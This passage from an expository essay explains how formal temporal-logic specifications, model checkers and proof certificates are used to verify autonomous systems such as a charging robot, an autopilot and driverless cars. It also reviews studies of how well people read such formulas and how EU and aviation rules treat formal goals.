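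The same study also derived requirements for single images, which allow some wrong estimates. When the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the centre line and turned sharply right, one requirement allows three of the nine possible estimates, two of which are wrong but harmless. Boeing's engineers could use such a rule to decide which mistakes matter. But the researchers think it is infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. They propose checking the estimates during operation instead, so the second premise of the assume-guarantee rule remains unproved.

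### Interactions that the contracts leave out

A contract describes a component only through the quantities it mentions. Suppose the dryer and the drainage pump in the flooding room share a fuse. Each passes its own tests, but when both run at once the fuse blows and neither works. The composition of their contracts is mathematically correct, but it describes a building where the dryer and the pump have separate power supplies. The auditor would need to know about the fuse to see that both contracts lack an assumption.

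The TaxiNet error table contains a simplification of this kind. Păsăreanu and colleagues treated errors in distance and heading as independent, and noted that a single table covering both would be more precise. Bad light could plausibly cause both errors at once, and the aircraft may then be in more danger than we would estimate from the separate error rates.

Testing the assembled system could reveal such interactions, but it is less clear how to combine tests of separate parts. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) lists as an open question whether methods for testing ordinary properties carry over soundly to contracts. The question matters most for components such as neural networks, for which tests are often the main evidence.

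## What model checkers and specification checkers establish

Premise 4 is that an auditor can use existing tools to answer their questions. The main tool is the model checker, which searches a model of a system for a counterexample, which is a trace that violates the formula. Other tools check the formula alone and can find mistakes in it before anyone has built a system.

### Searching for a forbidden trace

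Suppose an engineer writes a controller that always takes the shortest route to a charger. In a small test room, that route leads from bare floor through water to the charger, where the robot stays. The engineer wants to check the W version of the water rule, G(water → (¬charge W dry)). A model checker that uses automata works in four steps:

1. It negates the formula, which gives F(water ∧ (¬dry U (charge ∧ ¬dry))). In English, the robot is on water at some step and then reaches a charger before it reaches a drying tile.
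2. It turns the negation into an automaton. The water rule's three states, "dry", "wet" and "broken", are enough, but now only "broken" is accepting.
3. It combines the automaton with the model, so that each state of the product pairs a tile with an automaton state.
4. It searches the product for a trace that the automaton accepts.

Here the product goes from (bare floor, dry) to (water, wet) to (charger, broken). The last state is accepting, so the tool returns the counterexample "bare floor, water, charger". If the engineer sends the robot over a drying tile after the water, the product ends in (charger, dry) without ever reaching "broken", so the new route passes.

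For a liveness rule, the tool must look for a loop. The negation of "eventually charge" is "never charge", so a counterexample is a cycle that the robot can reach and then repeat forever without charging, such as driving back and forth between two bare tiles. Searching the model can therefore prove a liveness violation, while a finite log of the real robot cannot prove one.

Each of the two routes produces only one trace, so the engineer could have watched the robot instead. An exhaustive search is more useful when the model branches. Suppose a draught sometimes blows the robot off the drying tile and back into the water, and the controller heads straight for the charger once it has used a drying tile. The tool returns the trace "bare floor, water, drying tile, water, charger". If the draught catches the robot on one visit in 32, a tester who runs it twenty times has a 53 per cent chance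 of never seeing this happen.

### State explosion

If each of five robots can be on any of 64 tiles and either wet or dry, each robot has 128 possible states, and the five together have 128⁵, or about 34 billion. Each additional robot multiplies the total by 128. Engineers call this growth state explosion, and it is the main limit on model checking.

Symbolic model checkers reduce the problem by storing whole sets of states as formulas. The formula "Robot 1 is wet" describes 17 billion of these states with one variable. The checker starts with the set of bad states, adds every state that can lead there in one step, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The system is safe if its starting state is not in the final set. Many tools store these sets as binary decision diagrams, which merge the repeated parts of a truth table, but the diagrams can also become too large.

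Bounded model checking looks only for violations after a fixed number of steps, n. The checker builds a formula stating that the first state is a legal start, each later state follows legally from the one before, and the last state is bad. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies it, then looks for a solution. For the shortest-route robot, the formula has no solution at n = 1, and the solution at n = 2 is the counterexample. This method finds short counterexamples quickly, but finding none up to n = 50 does not rule out a violation at step 51.

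A SAT solver can also help prove that no violation exists in a run of any length. The tool looks for an inductive invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every possible step and excludes every bad state. For the route over the drying tile without the draught, one invariant is "the robot has never charged wet, and if it is wet, it is on the water tile". Every step preserves it because the only move from the water tile leads to the drying tile. The IC3 algorithm builds such invariants automatically. *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses IC3 as its main method.

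*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) gives a rough idea of what tools that check circuit designs can now do. Each tool had an hour per problem on a 16-core machine. One tool, rIC3, solved 274 of the 330 safety problems about circuits described bit by bit. Together, the tools left unsolved 86 of the 594 bit-level problems and 171 of the 640 that described circuits in terms of whole numbers and blocks of memory. The organisers had removed the problems that every entrant could solve within ten seconds, so the failure rate on ordinary designs is probably lower. But circuits are finite and exactly described, so these results may be a poor guide to how well tools could check a car in traffic.

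### Adding probabilities

An ordinary model checker treats the draught as a possible event, without accounting for how often it happens. Probabilistic model checkers, of which PRISM and Storm are the best known, take a model with probabilities and calculate the chance that a trace satisfies the formula.

Suppose the draught blows the robot into the water with probability 1/32 each time it leaves the drying tile. A sensor then notices the water nine times in ten and sends the robot back to dry off. Otherwise the robot charges wet. If x is the probability that a robot on the drying tile eventually charges wet, then

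x = 1/32 × (0.1 + 0.9x)

because a robot that returns to the drying tile faces the same risk again. The solution is about 0.32 per cent. In a larger model, the tool solves one such equation for every state. If the designer has left some choices open, as in a Markov decision process, it calculates the highest and lowest probability that any policy could produce.

The answer depends on the probabilities that the designer supplies. If the sensor detects the water only half the time, the risk rises fivefold, to about 1.6 per cent. An auditor therefore needs evidence for the sensor's detection rate as well as the tool's output.

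### Checking the specification itself

A specification checker can test whether a set of rules is consistent by searching for a trace that satisfies all of them. This test is weak because a single trace that avoids the conflict is enough to pass it. The Singapore rules about parked vehicles and solid white lines pass, since a driver who never meets a parked vehicle obeys both. To expose the conflict, the auditor has to add the condition that a van blocks a narrow lane beside a solid white line. Realizability checks are stronger because they test whether the system can satisfy the rules whatever the environment does.

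A rule is redundant if the other rules already imply it. To check a rule, the tool searches for a trace that breaks it but satisfies all the others. No trace can satisfy "never touch lava" and break "never touch lava while wet", so the second rule is redundant if the first is present. The same kind of search is used to compare two versions of a goal.

A formula can also pass for an uninteresting reason. If the engineer's model of the room contains no water, any controller satisfies the water rule, including the one that takes the shortest route. The formula then holds vacuously. A tool can detect this by replacing part of the formula with something stronger and checking again. Replacing "¬charge W dry" with "false" turns the rule into G(water → false), which means that the robot is never on water. If the model satisfies this stronger rule too, the original pass doesn't show whether the robot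 dries off before charging.

### FRET and the Lockheed Martin problems

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers apply these checks to requirements written in a restricted English with a fixed meaning, such as "when in roll_hold mode Autopilot shall immediately satisfy ...". It translates each sentence into temporal logic, draws a diagram of its meaning, and lets users try out example traces.

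*The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, 2020) tested FRET on ten problems that Lockheed Martin engineers had based on flight control and vehicle management. Each problem came with plain-English requirements and a model in Simulink, a program for designing control systems. The researchers formalised 69 of the 74 requirements. Two of the other five remained unclear even with an expert's help. The model checker Kind 2 analysed 64 requirements with a two-hour limit. It proved 23, found counterexamples to 23 and reached no answer on 18. The undecided ones included all four requirements for a small neural network with two inputs. The researchers could analyse every requirement that applied to a single component of the autopilot, but none that applied to the whole aircraft.

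Some counterexamples revealed faults in the requirements. One requirement was for an autopilot to switch to standby when the pilot was in control. Another was for it to switch to its normal state when the sensor data were good and the system was supported. Both conditions can hold at once, but the autopilot cannot enter both states. The researchers restricted the second requirement to times when the pilot was not in control, and Kind 2 then proved it.

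Another requirement took four attempts. If an aircraft is banking by more than 30 degrees when the pilot switches on "roll hold", the autopilot should set its target to 30 degrees in the same direction. The first version applied only when the condition changed from false to true, and the second did not limit the rule to the moment of switching on. The third did, but Kind 2 found a trace in which the aircraft banks at −90 degrees at that moment and the autopilot sets the target to 0 instead of −30. The model was using the bank angle from one time step earlier. The fourth version requires the target to equal that earlier angle, and Kind 2 proved it valid.

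They did this to understand the model, which they believe is wrong or incomplete. But the fourth version no longer limits the target to 30 degrees. A company that filed only this version could truthfully call it verified, so an auditor should also ask for the counterexamples and earlier versions.

Mavridou and colleagues also checked for vacuity by testing whether each rule's trigger condition could ever occur. They found that one of the autopilot's modes was unreachable, so any rule triggered by that mode was true of the model whatever the rule required.

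NASA now lists consistency analysis among FRET's functions, and the tool has spread to other fields. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) review four of their own case studies and consider FRET suitable for eliciting requirements and tracing them to formal specifications. In the most demanding recent test, described in *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) translated 146 requirements from the hazard analysis of a robot that helps people dress and found that 117 were distinct.

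Merging duplicates can hide a loss of meaning. The dressing robot had one requirement to listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and another to stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same formal sentence, which covers stopping the feedback but not listening. A redundancy checker would correctly report that the two sentences are identical, but an auditor would need the original English to see that the listening requirement is missing.

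The researchers also ran realizability checks, which found a conflict between a rule that made the robot confirm a command immediately when there was ambiguity or risk and rules that made it first use several ways of communicating. The checks also found many cases where the requirements did not describe the robot's starting state well enough. The checker timed out on several groups of requirements and crashed on one. The researchers proposed a fix for the conflict and ran the check again, but do not report the outcome. For the ten requirements with probabilities, FRET's realizability check ignores the probability. One of these requires the robot to detect a potential collision with probability at least 0.9, so a robot that misses one potential collision in ten would comply.

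### A verified decision-maker for an unmanned aircraft

*Verifying Autonomous Systems* reports a check on an agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, that makes decisions for an unmanned aircraft. A tool called AJPF runs the agent's own code through every possible execution, so nobody has to write a separate model. Whenever a sensor report might arrive, AJPF explores one branch in which it does and another in which it does not.

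The researchers translated three of the British Rules of the Air into formulas about the agent's beliefs, and AJPF verified all three:

- If the agent believes that something is approaching head-on, it believes that its own direction is to the right.
- If it believes that it is changing heading near an aerodrome, and does not believe that anyone has told it otherwise, it does not believe that its direction is to the right.
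- If it believes that it is taxiing, it believes that it has clearance to taxi.

Suppose an aircraft approaches head-on while the agent is changing heading near an aerodrome without instructions. The first formula requires the agent to believe it is heading right, and the second forbids that belief. If both formulas hold in the same model, this situation never arises in that model, and an auditor should check whether it can arise at real airports. The researchers note that formalising such rules can reveal inconsistencies in them.

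Failed proofs were also useful. In a related study, researchers tried to prove that a satellite would always eventually return to its path after a fuel leak, and the attempt exposed several bugs. In one, a request to move elsewhere arrived during the recovery, and the satellite tried to go to two places at once. A tester would have found this only by sending the request at just the right time.

### What "verified" means, and how to check it

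A "verified" verdict means that, according to a particular tool, every trace of a particular model satisfies a particular formula. An auditor therefore needs to know which versions of the tool, model and formula were used.

Tools contain bugs. In the Lockheed Martin study, Kind 2 failed to detect that some of the autopilot's signals depended on each other in a circle, which its input language forbids. A developer confirmed and fixed the bug, after which Kind 2 could no longer analyse the complete autopilot.

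An auditor can rely less on the tool if it also produces a certificate, which is evidence that a simpler program can check. For a violation, the certificate is the counterexample, and the checker replays it on the model. For a proof, it can be an inductive invariant. With the robot's invariant, the checker only has to confirm that it holds at the start, that every step preserves it, and that it rules out charging while wet. This check is the same however the tool found the invariant, so *Neural Model Checking* (2024) can train neural networks to serve as certificates. Because a network may be wrong, the method accepts it only after a formal check.

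The hardware competition made certificates compulsory in 2024. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, found that checking them added 34 per cent to the running time of the winner, rIC3. The certificates for proofs were on average 1.74 times the size of the original circuit. The number of tools taking part still rose, from three in the previous edition to nine.

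In 2025, where the rules required a certificate, an answer counted only if its certificate passed. On bit-level problems, 23 of 833 counterexamples and 9 of 992 proof certificates were incorrect. An incorrect certificate leaves the auditor without evidence for the verdict, though the verdict may still be correct. Checking the certificates took 33 hours in total, compared with 900 hours for solving the problems.

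The competition does not yet require certificates for proofs of liveness. Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta (2025), in *Certifying rlive*, show how to generate such certificates for one recent algorithm and check them with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from its rules. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) describes certificates for probabilistic results. In the draught example, a company could claim that the risk is at most 0.33 per cent. Putting 0.0033 into the right-hand side of the equation gives 0.00322. This is no larger than 0.0033, which proves the claim without solving the equation.

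Some certificates are too long for a regulator to check. In *iSMC*, Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) replace the certificate with a series of questions. Their tool records the operations it performed and translates them into polynomials. For example, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which is 1 if either variable is 1 and 0 if both are 0. The checker then requests the values of these polynomials at random points, modulo a very large prime. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a small fraction of points, so a false claim almost certainly produces a wrong answer somewhere.

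In the experiments, the chance of missing a false result was at most about one in four million. The checker never needed more than 3.6 seconds, even though the tool had up to 15 minutes for each problem. A regulator with a laptop could therefore check results from a company's server without trusting the server. The company would need more computing time, because the tool was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker.

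A certificate covers only the model and formula that the checker receives. If FRET mistranslates a sentence, or an engineer exports the wrong version of the Simulink model, the certificate will still pass.

### The model and the machine

Critics correctly point out that model checking proves something about a model, not about the machine that can injure people. A certificate does not change this. But an LTL verdict carries over from the model to the machine on the condition that every trace the machine can produce is also a trace of the model. This condition fails if, for example, the model omits a puddle that can make the machine behave in a way the model does not allow.

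Designers can make this condition easier to meet by allowing the model to do more than the machine can. Mavridou and colleagues did this with functions that Kind 2 could not handle. For example, they let the cosine take any value between −1 and 1. A proof that holds for every such value also holds for the real cosine. But a counterexample may be impossible in reality. Kind 2 returned one in which the cosine of 0 was 0.

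Checking the program itself, as AJPF does, removes one possible mismatch, but the program still runs on hardware and depends on sensors. Timing can also differ between the model and the machine. FRET's formulas require the dressing robot to stop "immediately" after losing track of the user, where "immediately" means at the same step of the model. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this does not show that the physical robot stops without delay.

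*DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) lists the ways in which an argument for a system's safety can fail, including wrong or missing assumptions, untrustworthy tools, faulty code, and notations whose meanings don't match. Certificates help only with the tools. It recommends arguments whose individual steps a sceptical reviewer can easily challenge. As a warning, it cites a British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after fuel leaked near an exposed hot pipe. All fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a long written argument that it was safe, but the document distracted from the simple requirement to keep fuel away from sources of ignition.

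A formal model can make such steps easier to challenge, because the proof depends on definite claims about the world. For example, the model of the charging robot includes a draught at the drying tile and nowhere else. An auditor can measure the air in the building, and a single log of the robot drifting on another tile is enough to show that the model is wrong.

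## Whether people can read formal goals

A formula has exactly one meaning, but a reader can still misread it. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) makes the usual case for formal specifications, that they are exact where prose is ambiguous. Exactness is enough for a model checker, but a human auditor also has to apply the logic's rules correctly. The charging robot's water rule, G(water → (¬charge U dry)), is easy to misread. Someone who reads U as if it were W will give the rule the meaning it would have with W in place of U.

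### A game of capture the flag

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell a good specification from a bad one. They recruited 62 adults, some from a pool of volunteers from the public and some by emailing formal methods research groups. Participants judged specifications for a blue team playing capture the flag on a grid. Blue wins by reaching the flag and bringing it home while avoiding any red players, who never move.

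Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case showed a starting position and a specification in STL, and the participant decided whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it and still lets blue lose. The specification appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants first read an explanation of the notation and worked through practice questions with feedback. They earned more money for each correct answer.

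Participants got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33 per cent, but half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50 per cent.

People usually recognised a valid specification, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. In a safety audit, approving a faulty specification is worse than rejecting a valid one. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An auditor who did this with the charging robot's first two rules would find a dry route to the charger and approve them, without noticing that the rules also allow a wet one.

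Participants preferred the English text to the other formats, but it did not make them significantly more accurate, so unfamiliar symbols cannot have been the only problem. Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little; its correlation with score was 0.28. The 13 people who rated themselves as familiar were very confident whether they were right or wrong, so a regulator could not have used their confidence to decide which of their answers to trust.

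Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. None had tested this claim on anyone other than its authors. The papers they cite for making such claims include Li and colleagues' hot-dog paper and one on classifying time series that Vazquez-Chanlatte co-wrote.

Siu and colleagues do not apply their result directly to real robots. The participants were all new to the task and had little training, whereas a working engineer would know the system and have some idea of how often its specifications are faulty. A wrong answer cost a participant 67 cents in lost pay, but an engineer might lose a job over one. Even the experts may have lacked practice, because people in formal methods rarely check specifications by hand. Siu and colleagues also cite Vinter's earlier research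 on another formal language, Z, which found that years of experience predicted accurate reading better than the type of training did. The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that anyone can read a formal goal, but much weaker evidence about whether a regulator's staff could read one after five years in the job.

### Common misreadings of LTL

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began with a talk about using LTL to plan robot movements. The speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed. Two of the researchers were there and wondered how common this was.

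In one study, students and researchers translated short formulas about coloured lights into English, and English sentences into linear temporal logic (LTL). *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with other groups. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

| Group | Study | People | Formula to English | English to formula |
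|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 2022 | 57 | 23 | 47 |
| Researchers who had used or met LTL | 2022 | 29 | 15 | 28 |
| Logic students, 2022 | 2022 | 11 | 24 | 47 |
| Students on a course about LTLf, 2023 | 2024 | 22 | 16 | 21 |
| Students on the same course, 2024 | 2024 | 18 | 16 | 25 |
| Symposium on finite-trace logics | 2024 | 24 | 20 | 34 |
| Engineering students, after reading a textbook | 2024 | 31 | 48 | 66 |
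| Engineering students, after a lecture | 2024 | 24 | 39 | 63 |

The groups did not all answer the same questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But in every row, people made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them.

A common misreading was to treat "until" as if its second part never had to happen, which would mislead an auditor about the water rule. About half of the 2021 logic students, and nine of the eleven in 2022, made this mistake at least once, as did two of the researchers.

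Another error involves the word "eventually". Suppose that a robot must charge exactly once, and somebody writes

F(charge ∧ X G ¬charge)

This seems to read "eventually the robot charges, and after that it never charges again". Now take the trace "charger, bare floor, charger", followed by bare floor forever. At the first step the robot charges, but it charges again later, so the part in brackets is false there. At the third step the robot charges and never does so again, so the part in brackets is true. "Eventually" needs only one such step, so the formula accepts a robot that charged twice, and it would accept one that charged twenty times. The writer was presumably thinking of the first charge, but F can pick any step. A correct version rules out earlier charges explicitly:

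¬charge U (charge ∧ X G ¬charge)

In the 2024 study, 14 people wrote the faulty version for a red light that must be on exactly once. Four of them were in the symposium group, which included leading researchers on this kind of logic. The 2022 study found the same assumption about "eventually" in a published robotics paper.

These percentages probably overstate how often people misread an ordinary short formula, because the researchers chose questions that people had already gotten wrong. Participants also worked without a solver, and the formulas described lights and toy trains instead of a machine they knew. But the formulas were tiny, and even the charging robot's small goal is longer than any of them.

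*Eventually, Understanding*, by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, describes an online tutor that uses this catalogue of errors. The tutor creates wrong options by rewriting a correct formula so that each option matches one known misconception. For example, one option might reflect the mistaken belief that "x until y" requires x to stop when y begins. If a learner picks it, the tutor explains the mistake, shows a trace that refutes it and asks more questions on the same point. To measure progress, the researchers relate the chance of a correct answer to the number of questions a learner has already answered, adjusting for differences between learners and the difficulty of the formula. This measures improvement on the tutor's own exercises, not whether a regulator trained this way would catch a bad specification. Siu and colleagues suggest that training in auditing, where people practise finding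 broken rules, may help more than further training in logic.

### Teaching a goal by example

Vazquez-Chanlatte accepts in his dissertation that formal specifications can be hard to understand. He proposes that a machine explain its goal through example traces chosen for that purpose.

A robot that simply does its job may not reveal all the rules it follows. If it goes straight to the charger and never gets wet, an observer learns nothing about drying off. The dissertation's algorithm therefore simulates a learner. It starts with some ordinary demonstrations, works out which wrong rules the learner might infer from them, and then searches for demonstrations that fit the true rule well and the wrong rules badly. It repeats this a few times, since the new demonstrations may suggest new wrong rules. For the charging robot, the algorithm found a demonstration in which a gust of wind blows the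 robot into water it was trying to avoid, and the robot then goes to a drying tile before it charges.

He tested the method on 250 people recruited online. Half of the design compared participants who saw the chosen demonstrations with participants who saw ordinary ones. Participants saw two demonstrations for each of five tasks. After each task, they described the robot's rules and labelled five new colour sequences as good or bad.

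The chosen demonstrations made no significant difference on the two tasks that only required visiting some colours in order and avoiding others. They raised scores on two tasks with a conditional rule, one of which was equivalent to the charging robot's goal. Results varied widely on the remaining task, in which two separate conditions triggered the same duty. Vazquez-Chanlatte thinks two demonstrations were too few for that task, and his algorithm has no principled way to decide how many are enough.

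The gain came where ordinary demonstrations were least informative, which supports the idea that choosing the examples helped. But participants knew beforehand that every rule would have one of three forms: go to a colour, avoid a colour, or go to one colour after visiting another. A regulator facing an unfamiliar machine would not know this. The study also compared one set of examples with another, so it doesn't show whether examples work better than a formula or a plain English sentence.

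Software engineers have a similar practice of writing a requirement as a set of concrete cases. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) quotes Martin Fowler's warning that such examples "only highlight a few points" and leave readers to work out the general rule.

### Asking to see a behaviour

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the user choose the examples. The system holds a library of recorded clips of a trained neural network driving a car on a simulated motorway. The user uses menus to pick a starting situation, an ending situation and a condition in between, for example "starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4, and stays behind another car throughout". The system turns this into an LTLf formula, runs the corresponding automaton over the clips and plays those that satisfy the formula.

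Pilot studies led to the menus. When people could type whatever they liked about a video-game frog, they asked about things like the frog taking its time before jumping onto a log. No formula could capture that until someone defined "taking its time."

The researchers then tested 40 people recruited online, and excluded two who finished suspiciously fast. After about ten minutes of training, participants matched queries with clips or with English descriptions, choosing from four options each time. They got about 90 per cent right on four of the six questions and did better than chance on the other two. In roughly nine in ten of the mistakes, people either confused "behind" with "in front of" or ignored the condition in between.

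These scores are far better than those in the capture-the-flag study, but the tasks differ so much that we can infer little about the people from the gap. ASQ-IT's users had to recognise one behaviour at a time, in a small part of the logic, while Siu and colleagues asked about every plan a specification allowed. The mistakes still matter because some users ignored a condition on the whole clip, and most safety rules take that form.

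Even the makers of a carefully designed tool can make mistakes. To illustrate "always in lane 1", the ASQ-IT paper describes one clip that leaves the lane in its last frame and another that stays in it throughout, but it wrongly labels the first as satisfying the condition and the second as violating it.

In a second study, 13 graduate students tried to find out what triggered a sudden change in a car's driving. Eight used ASQ-IT and five watched important moments that had been selected automatically. Amitai and colleagues report that the ASQ-IT group did better, although groups this small give only a rough indication. One ASQ-IT user, working through a list of four possible triggers, became confident after watching a dozen clips that fitted the third and never tested the fourth. The same person had to be reminded that a search shows only clips that match it. This limit matters for audits,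 because if no clip of a collision turns up, the car may be safe, or nobody may have recorded the right situation.

### Questions that separate rival formulas

Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving a single one, because this might reduce their tendency to say yes. Formal tools make the choice easy to present, because a search comparing two formulas returns a trace that satisfies one but not the other. The person only has to decide whether that trace is acceptable.

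For the robot that must charge exactly once, of the two formulas above, only the faulty one allows the trace "charger, bare floor, charger, bare floor". Anyone who knows what the robot should do can reject this trace, and so rule out the faulty formula without reading it.

Prasad and colleagues use this idea in a method called PICK. A language model proposes several formulas for an English sentence, and a program adds variants containing known misconceptions. The user then classifies traces until one formula is left. If none is left, PICK reports a problem instead of guessing. In a study of people with essentially no knowledge of LTL, the median user classified 8 traces with three candidates, 10 with seven and 13 with nine. The effort is modest, but these medians do not measure how often people ended up with the formula they wanted.

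Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, start without any formula and consider every one up to a certain size. In tests on 36 target formulas, their program was given ten labelled traces and needed about six more on average to find the right formula among up to 5.1 million candidates. Correct hints in English, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup", reduced the number of questions it needed by up to 16 per cent.

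The teacher in these experiments was a program that always labelled traces correctly. People will sometimes mislabel traces, and because the method discards every formula that disagrees with a label, one wrong label permanently removes the right formula. If a person mislabels one trace in twenty, independently each time, the chance of at least one mistake in 16 labels is about 56 per cent. A version for human auditors would have to repeat some questions or keep formulas that disagree with a few labels. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also replaces the user with a program that knows the answer, so its results don't account for human error either.

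*Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) is based on the idea that people usually understand test cases more easily than formal specifications. The 2024 misconceptions study gives this some support. Students on the LTLf course made mistakes on only 2 to 3 per cent of questions about whether a given trace satisfied a given formula, compared with 16 per cent when they described a formula in English. Engineering students, however, got 20 to 27 per cent of the trace questions wrong. Those questions also required reading a formula. Judging a trace against one's own intentions does not, so it should be easier, but this needs to be tested separately.

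Experienced users may benefit too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates example signals for a formula so that its writer can compare them with what they meant. The researchers, who had backgrounds in logic, report that it helped them correct their own formulas for dangerous road situations, but they give no controlled comparison.

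### Translation by language models

A language model can translate an English sentence into a formula or explain a formula in English. The auditor then doesn't have to read the notation, but must still judge whether the translation is right. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) treats this as a central difficulty. A model may produce a grammatically correct LTL formula, but a person without training in formal methods will struggle to tell whether it matches the requirement. The paper has models explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents, and discusses a tool that draws the formula as a timeline.

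Prasad and colleagues give an example in which a sentence requires a red light to be on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. One candidate translation is r ∧ F G ¬r, where r means that the light is on. This formula wrongly requires the light to be on in the first state, and wrongly allows it to stay on or flash for any finite time before going off for good. An English explanation by the same model could easily repeat the original sentence and hide both errors. A timeline drawn directly from the formula is safer in this respect, because the drawing program doesn't use the sentence.

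*LTLGuard* (2026) combines small language models with symbolic reasoning. Such reasoning can reject a formula that is malformed or contradicts another, but r ∧ F G ¬r has neither fault.

A translator with a high accuracy score can still get several requirements wrong. A model that translated 95 per cent of sentences correctly would do much better than the researchers in the 2022 study, who got 28 per cent of their formulas wrong. But it would still produce about six wrong formulas for the dressing robot's 117 distinct requirements, and the score would not show which ones. The auditor could look for them by checking traces, one requirement at a time. At ten traces each, that is 1,170 judgements, which is a lot of work but perhaps not too much for a machine that handles people.

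### Leaving the reading to tools

Defenders of formal goals can reply that auditors don't need to read formulas, just as people checking a spreadsheet don't redo the multiplication by hand. If a tool can report that version 2 of the water rule newly permits the trace "drying tile, water, charger", the auditor only needs to recognize that this trace is dangerous.

This is a good reply to Siu and colleagues' main result. Their participants had to consider every plan a specification allowed, and model checkers do that kind of exhaustive search well while people do it badly. The reply also changes premise 2, which now requires that the formula be exact so that the tool can use it, and that people understand the tool's answers.

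They also have to ask the tool the right questions. This often means writing a formula, the task at which every group in the table did worst. An auditor who wants to know whether the robot charges exactly once, but types the faulty version, may get the answer "yes" for a robot that charges twice. Greenman and colleagues warn in their 2022 study that using a tool will not necessarily expose such a mistake, since the system and the formula may be wrong in the same way. Menus like ASQ-IT's reduce this risk by limiting what people can ask. A regulator could similarly publish a fixed set of questions that experts have checked, though it will not suit every machine.

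People can misunderstand the words in a question even when its logic is sound. Some ASQ-IT users misunderstood an atomic proposition, confusing "behind" with "in front of". Comparing formulas will not reveal that the auditor and the designer mean different things by "behind" or "wet".

Tools also depend on people to supply the alternatives. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* notes that when a program picks tests by how well they separate a set of candidates, it can only find differences among those candidates. If the robot's designer and the language model both omit water, none of the formulas will mention it, and the auditor will never see a trace in which the robot charges while wet.

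## What regulators ask for and how rules become formulas

A regulator who wants to use formal goals needs an approval process that accepts them, and aviation has one. Makers of airborne software usually follow the standard DO-178C. In 2011 its publisher, RTCA, issued DO-333, a supplement on formal methods that lets a maker replace some of the standard's reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't, and the maker must justify the assumptions behind each analysis. Some tests on the actual hardware are still required.

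DO-333 permits formal methods but does not require them. It gives certification credit for verification, so a proof about the wrong requirement can still earn credit. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has also studied formal methods for trained neural networks, but its guidance on machine learning does not require them.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an auditable goal. Annex IV requires the technical documentation for high-risk AI systems to cover the design assumptions and what the system is designed to optimise for. These are roughly the two things an auditor wants to know about the charging robot. But a company can supply both in prose, or describe a reward function whose consequences are hard to work out. The Act also leaves most requirements for cars and aircraft to the laws written for those vehicles.

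### Rules for driverless vehicles

The EU's main technical rules for driverless vehicles are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission has since amended. The original text requires a vehicle to obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in and to keep "appropriate distances" from other road users, but it gives no number for those distances.

A few requirements are almost formulas already. If passengers may stand and no specific traffic rule applies, the vehicle's horizontal acceleration must not exceed 2.4 metres per second squared, which can be written as G(acceleration ≤ 2.4). Under the regulation, exceeding the limit may be appropriate in an emergency, so even this rule needs an exception.

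The central requirement is that the vehicle be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable situations. This limits harm over many journeys rather than behavior in a single trace, so a company could prove that its car obeys every traffic rule and still have to show that the car is safe enough.

The regulation requires manufacturers to state their assumptions by describing the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the vehicle is built for, such as weather, light, road type and area. It also requires the car to detect that it is leaving this domain, warn any operator and come to a safe stop. An auditor could write this duty as a second guarantee that applies when the first assumption fails. Without it, a plain implication such as "if the assumptions hold, the car meets its guarantees" would require nothing of the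 car once it began to snow on a route designed for dry weather.

The manufacturer's information form has headings for specifications, acceptance criteria, and methods for checking that the vehicle follows traffic rules. A company could file a formula under any of these headings. Neither the form nor the list of performance requirements mentions temporal logic or automata, so formal goals are optional here too.

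The compulsory records would be of limited use for checking a formula. For each listed event, such as a collision or the start of emergency braking, the automated driving system must store the event's type, reason, date, position and time to within a second. Those entries do not include the distance to the car in front, so an auditor would need more data from the manufacturer to check a safe-distance rule.

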